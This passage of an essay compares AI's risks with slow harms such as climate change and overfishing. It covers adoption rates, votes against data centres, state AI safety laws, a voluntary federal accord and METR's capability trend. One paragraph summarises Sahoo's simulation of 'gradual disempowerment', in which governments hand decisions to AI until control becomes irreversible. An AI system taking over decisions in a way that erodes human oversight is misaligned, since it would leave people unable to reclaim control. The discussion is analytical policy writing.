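The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for calm in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after the first power station, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganize work. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. A widely used hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but then missed two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scores,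 and found that most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Between December 2025 and May 2026, only 17 to 20 per cent of American firms used AI, so there is still a gap between what AI can do and what firms do with it.

Slow adoption gives people time to respond, as climate change did, but they may not use it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will be adopted slowly, it resembles the older slow harms more closely, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

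### Votes, laws and voluntary promises

The Pew Research Center found in 2025 that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Many also worried about effects that are hard to see, with 53 per cent expecting AI to make people worse at thinking creatively and only 16 per cent expecting an improvement.

Americans' votes on AI, however, have mostly concerned the data centres that house its computers. On 3 November 2026, by CNBC's count, they voted on 41 local measures in ten states to restrict these centres. Political Wire reported that opponents won nearly all of the votes. Capital B, a news organisation, reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and described complaints about utility bills, water use and air pollution. Reuters attributes part of the swing in that day's midterm elections to a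 backlash against the rapid construction of data centres.

People probably resist a higher electricity bill more readily than a loss of influence. West Germany, after all, accepted limits on sulphur once Germans thought their own forests were dying. But the town votes on data centres are weak evidence of such a preference, because towns control land use and voters were never asked whether an insurer may let AI settle claims. A town's refusal may also only send the data centre elsewhere. If enough towns refuse, computing will become more expensive, which would slow the spread of AI even though few voters intended it.

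State legislatures have acted quickly by historical standards. California passed its AI safety law less than three years after ChatGPT's release, while a national ban on workplace smoking came 23 years after the first credible warning about second-hand smoke. The Californian law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Its law covers companies with yearly revenue above $500 million, so that fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a company's yearly revenue. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028.

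All three laws mainly address dangerous failures of AI systems. A company could replace its entire staff and still comply with all of them. Britain acted just as quickly in 1947, when it made penicillin prescription-only, but six years later it let farmers feed the drug to healthy animals. A few rules do protect human roles. In 2025, for example, Illinois barred AI from acting as a therapist.

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. In September 2026 companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. On 3 December the White House said that six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. These promises also concern safety, and the accord sets no penalty for breaking them.

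Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that this preference for visible problems reinforces itself. Each emergency takes staff and money away from prevention, governments hand more decisions to AI to save time, and officials lose the ability to take them back. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual safeguards, though these figures depend on the model's assumptions. Real governments already divert resources from prevention to emergencies. The US government, for example, spent fifteen times as much on disaster relief as on preparedness.

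### Whether visible damage brings cooperation

The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that most shared problems get easier to solve over time. Overfishing starts as a prisoner's dilemma, but "an overfished sea pays nobody", so the reward for cheating shrinks and the game becomes a stag hunt. The post argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human mental work, is different because AI doesn't run out as people use it, the first country to build AGI might win for good, and rivals can't easily see how far ahead the others are.

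This argument is incomplete, because depletion changes a skipper's better choice only if it reduces the reward for cheating more than the reward for restraint. Suppose overfishing in the two-boat bay halves every number in the first table. If the other skipper holds back, a skipper now earns 2 by fishing hard and 1.5 by holding back. If the other fishes hard, those earnings are 0.5 and 0. Both skippers are poorer, but fishing hard is still the better choice for each. Depletion may well reduce the reward for restraint more, because a skipper who spares a depleted stock has to wait years for it to recover.

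Real fisheries only partly support the claim. The share of overfished stocks has more than tripled since 1974, so depletion has not generally corrected itself. Off Newfoundland, dense shoals hid the damage from the trawler crews causing it. Stocks that recovered usually did so after a government limited the catch and enforced the limit. Depletion sometimes pushed governments to do this. Canada extended its fishing zone after foreign fleets depleted the cod, and Congress tightened American law after many stocks declined. The post also says that fisheries need quotas and enforcement, but it overstates how much depletion itself contributes to recovery.

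AI may therefore be at less of a disadvantage than the post suggests. The post's argument is also about the race to build AGI, and parts of it don't apply to adoption, where employers decide again every year how much to automate and people can see lay-offs. But AI gets better and cheaper as more people use it, so if a firm automates too much, its returns won't shrink as an overfishing fleet's do.

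### The speed of AI and the speed of its effects

AI capabilities are growing much faster than carbon emissions, which have been rising by a fraction of a per cent a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimates that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and AI counts as able to complete a task if it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025, or a little more than threefold growth a year.

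Even specialists have trouble keeping up. In January, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, predicted that the best model would manage 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. By early March one model had reached about 12 hours, and the forecast already looked too cautious. Individual estimates are rough (the margin of error on that one ran from 5 to 66 hours), but the trend is firmer. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated it with more uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

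METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. Models are weaker where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked some models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Human influence depends a good deal on such judgment, so it need not decline as fast as task length grows.

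The American labour share, the one long series on people's economic position, has shrunk by about 0.7 per cent a year since 2000. That is well below the 2 to 3 per cent a year at which, by Rejeski's rule of thumb, the public starts to notice a change. AI itself is changing fast enough for everyone to see, which should help, but the speed also leaves less time to respond. The governor of Illinois signed the state's audit law in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028. If METR's trend continues, AI will by then handle tasks more than 25 times as long as those it could handle when the law was signed.
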